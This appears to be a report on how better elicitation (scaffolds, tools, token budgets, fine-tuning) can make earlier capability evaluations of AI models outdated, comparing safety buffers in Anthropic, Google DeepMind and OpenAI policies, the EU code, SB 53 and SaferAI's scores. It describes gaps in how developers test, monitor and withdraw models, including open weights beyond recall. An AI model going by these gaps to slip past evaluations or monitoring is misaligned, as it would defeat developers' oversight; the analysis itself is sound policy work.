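| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified score reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
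| Cybench score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench score reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, better elicitation was equivalent to 22 months of progress. A developer who tested only with the simple scaffold would have expected almost two more years to prepare. On the ability scale used earlier, the two forecasts for January 2026 are 1.7 units apart, more than the 1.5-unit buffer in the numerical illustration.

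The difference on Cybench is only 0.5 units, or six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance on it. If so, the small measured gap is a poor reason for a small safety margin. Cybench is also more relevant to safety than the other benchmark, since it tests a precursor to real attacks.

The forecast for strong elicitation was somewhat too high, judging by a score that Gringras and Salahshoor quote. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified over 25 trials, about 6 points below the forecast for January. The forecast of 54% was for one simple scaffold, so testing it would require running the models of early 2026 in that scaffold.

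The 90% forecast is now harder to judge because the benchmark has lost credibility. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore reach or miss 90% for reasons unrelated to its ability. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts relied on few leading models and did not account for the growing use of computation at run time.

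### The first safety buffers

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, set its safety buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its tests were meant to warn Anthropic while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the early rules set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

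Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called for an adequate safety buffer but gave no figure.

If gains from training and elicitation multiply, Anthropic's sixfold buffer was small compared with the survey's figures. A full fourfold increase in effective compute would leave room for a 1.5-fold elicitation gain (6/4). A fivefold gain would fit only if effective compute had grown less than 1.2-fold (6/5) since the last test, and a 20-fold gain would exceed the buffer even without further training. With Google DeepMind's sixfold interval, a 30-fold buffer would be needed to leave room for a fivefold gain.

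This comparison exaggerates the danger because most of the survey's gains are measured against a model without the enhancement, whereas a developer's tests should already include the obvious techniques. But Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that some of its early evaluations lacked step-by-step prompting or best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, although on some of the survey's benchmarks, step-by-step prompting alone produced a gain larger than the sixfold buffer.

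Anthropic also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. Its evaluators now had to match the effort it expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that fixed methods can become outdated and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because testing so often had forced teams to test less thoroughly. The longer interval should produce better evaluations, but it doubles the time a new technique can go unnoticed.

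The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a margin of sorts, because the company could release a model without stronger safeguards only if it found the model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

### What the current rules require

Two laws now apply alongside the companies' own policies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

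The EU code is the most specific about elicitation. It requires state-of-the-art methods, which can include fine-tuning and changes to scaffolding, tools, computation and prompts. Evaluators must at least match what realistic attackers could do, and they must test the model in the kind of system where people are expected to use it. SB 53 sets no such standard and leaves the method to each developer's framework.

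The companies' commitments are less detailed. Google seeks to apply "appropriate" scaffolding and computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet both sets of legal rules, promises state-of-the-art evaluations and treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's current policy has no elicitation standard, but the company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are risky.

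None of these rules gives a numerical margin for later elicitation. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment, but the developer chooses its size. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example, which is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. It applied the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra. This kind of margin helps when test results are ambiguous, but it gives no protection when a model clearly fails a test that it would have passed with a stronger elicitation method.

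If a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds but the company judges that it is still far from being dangerous, the company's response may include changing the threshold. That is reasonable if the test was too easy. But if the company misjudges how far the model is from being dangerous, changing the threshold could also delay the next warning.

Anthropic has replaced the fixed buffers in its safety policy with safety arguments. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong case that the model won't cause a catastrophe, but it stops short of promising to meet this standard no matter what its competitors do. A good safety case could allow for future improvements in elicitation, although the policy doesn't specify how much improvement to allow for.

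A newly published scaffold does not in itself oblige any of the three companies to re-test a released model:

- Google assesses a new model before its first external release. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its case for accepting the risk. An outsider's scaffold creates no new version of the model, although Google also monitors how people use its models after release and may run its tests more often.
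- OpenAI may assess risks after release. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and better elicitation could be one of them.
- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when someone improves an existing one.

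The EU code comes closest to requiring a re-test. Developers must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include new tools or more computation for the model and major advances in evaluation methods. The developer still decides whether a change is big enough to matter. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before it releases a new or substantially modified model, but this requirement would not normally cover a scaffold built by an outsider.

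Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute have a related weakness. Davidson and colleagues point out that a system for monitoring large training runs would not detect enhancements that use so little compute.

### Matching an attacker or leaving a larger margin

One argument for matching a realistic attacker's effort is that evaluators can't try everything. The likely attackers' skills and budget give them a definite target, which a developer can revise when the threat changes. If a developer instead used a much larger margin, and assumed that elicitation might improve every model as much as 20 times more training compute would, it would restrict many harmless models, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

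Google makes a narrower version of this argument about a model's ability to automate AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does, so its own rate of progress is useful evidence of what the model can do. The argument doesn't apply to hacking or biology, because Google's staff are not trying to carry out attacks in those areas.

The argument for a larger margin is that an attacker may not act until years after the test, when scaffolds are better and prices are lower. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also concedes that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. Matching the elicitation of today's attackers is therefore a sensible minimum, but it does not account for improvements that will arrive while the model is still in use.

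Developers can add a margin without predicting those improvements by triggering their safety rules at a low success rate. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. On the ability scale, a 10% success rate is 2.2 units below a 50% one. The largest gain in the controlled comparisons of scaffolds and fine-tuning was 2.1 units.

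A low pass mark requires more attempts per task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 30 in a row about 4% of the time. A low pass mark also doesn't help if the old elicitation method makes success impossible, as when the token budget is too small for the model to finish.

The best margin size probably depends on the field. METR's comparisons suggest that switching between competent general-purpose scaffolds changes little, which supports a modest margin for everyday software work. Naptime's specialised tools and the larger token budgets in AISI's tests produced much bigger gains in hacking, so the same margin would be hard to defend there.

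### How well policies and published studies keep up

The research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave a median overall score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 54%.

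Three of the criteria bear directly on outdated results:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Committing to a testing schedule | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Allowing for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |

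Even the top-scoring companies did only moderately well on post-training enhancements. Microsoft earned its score by committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months, partly to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

The assessment measures what companies have promised in writing, so a company's score may not match how well it tests. The scoring also involved judgement, and some of it is out of date because SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic received a perfect score on testing schedules for a rule that combined a compute trigger with a time limit, but its current policy has only the schedule for risk reports.

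Policymakers who can't see a developer's own tests may turn to academic studies, but these usually test models that are behind the best available. In an audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They measured how far each tested model was behind the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

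That median depends partly on estimated testing dates, because only 18.4% of the full texts reported one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report their methods carefully also tend to use newer models. The lag exists on both measures, but its size is uncertain.

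The index compares models but doesn't measure how well each study elicited them, so weak elicitation would add to the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could compound. If each of nine settings captures 90% of the available performance, and their effects are independent, the test captures 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Real settings interact and can make up for one another, so this figure is not an estimate of the typical shortfall.

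Readers can easily miss these limits. In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings, and adding a curve of scores at different token budgets would make it more useful.

### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that discovers an evaluation was too optimistic can still act if it hosts the model, because every request passes through its servers. It can search for signs of the new technique, block accounts, limit how much people use the model, switch off a tool or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor use this way may need smaller buffers and less exhaustive elicitation.

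Withdrawal still depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. An attacker who finds a better scaffold has a strong reason to keep it secret, and may finish the attack before the developer acts. Regular re-tests reduce this risk because they give the developer its own chance to find the technique.

None of these measures works on downloaded or stolen copies. Taking down the official download page doesn't delete those copies, and the developer doesn't see the requests people send them.

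Hosted and open models need very different margins. Suppose, for illustration, that better elicitation is equivalent to doubling training compute every year. A hosted model that its developer re-tests every six months needs a buffer of 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4× to cover that growth, plus an allowance for the time it takes to respond. An open model that remains useful to attackers for five years needs a buffer of 2^5 = 32×.

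Google allows the open release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Better elicitation could later reverse that judgement, but Google could not take the weights back.
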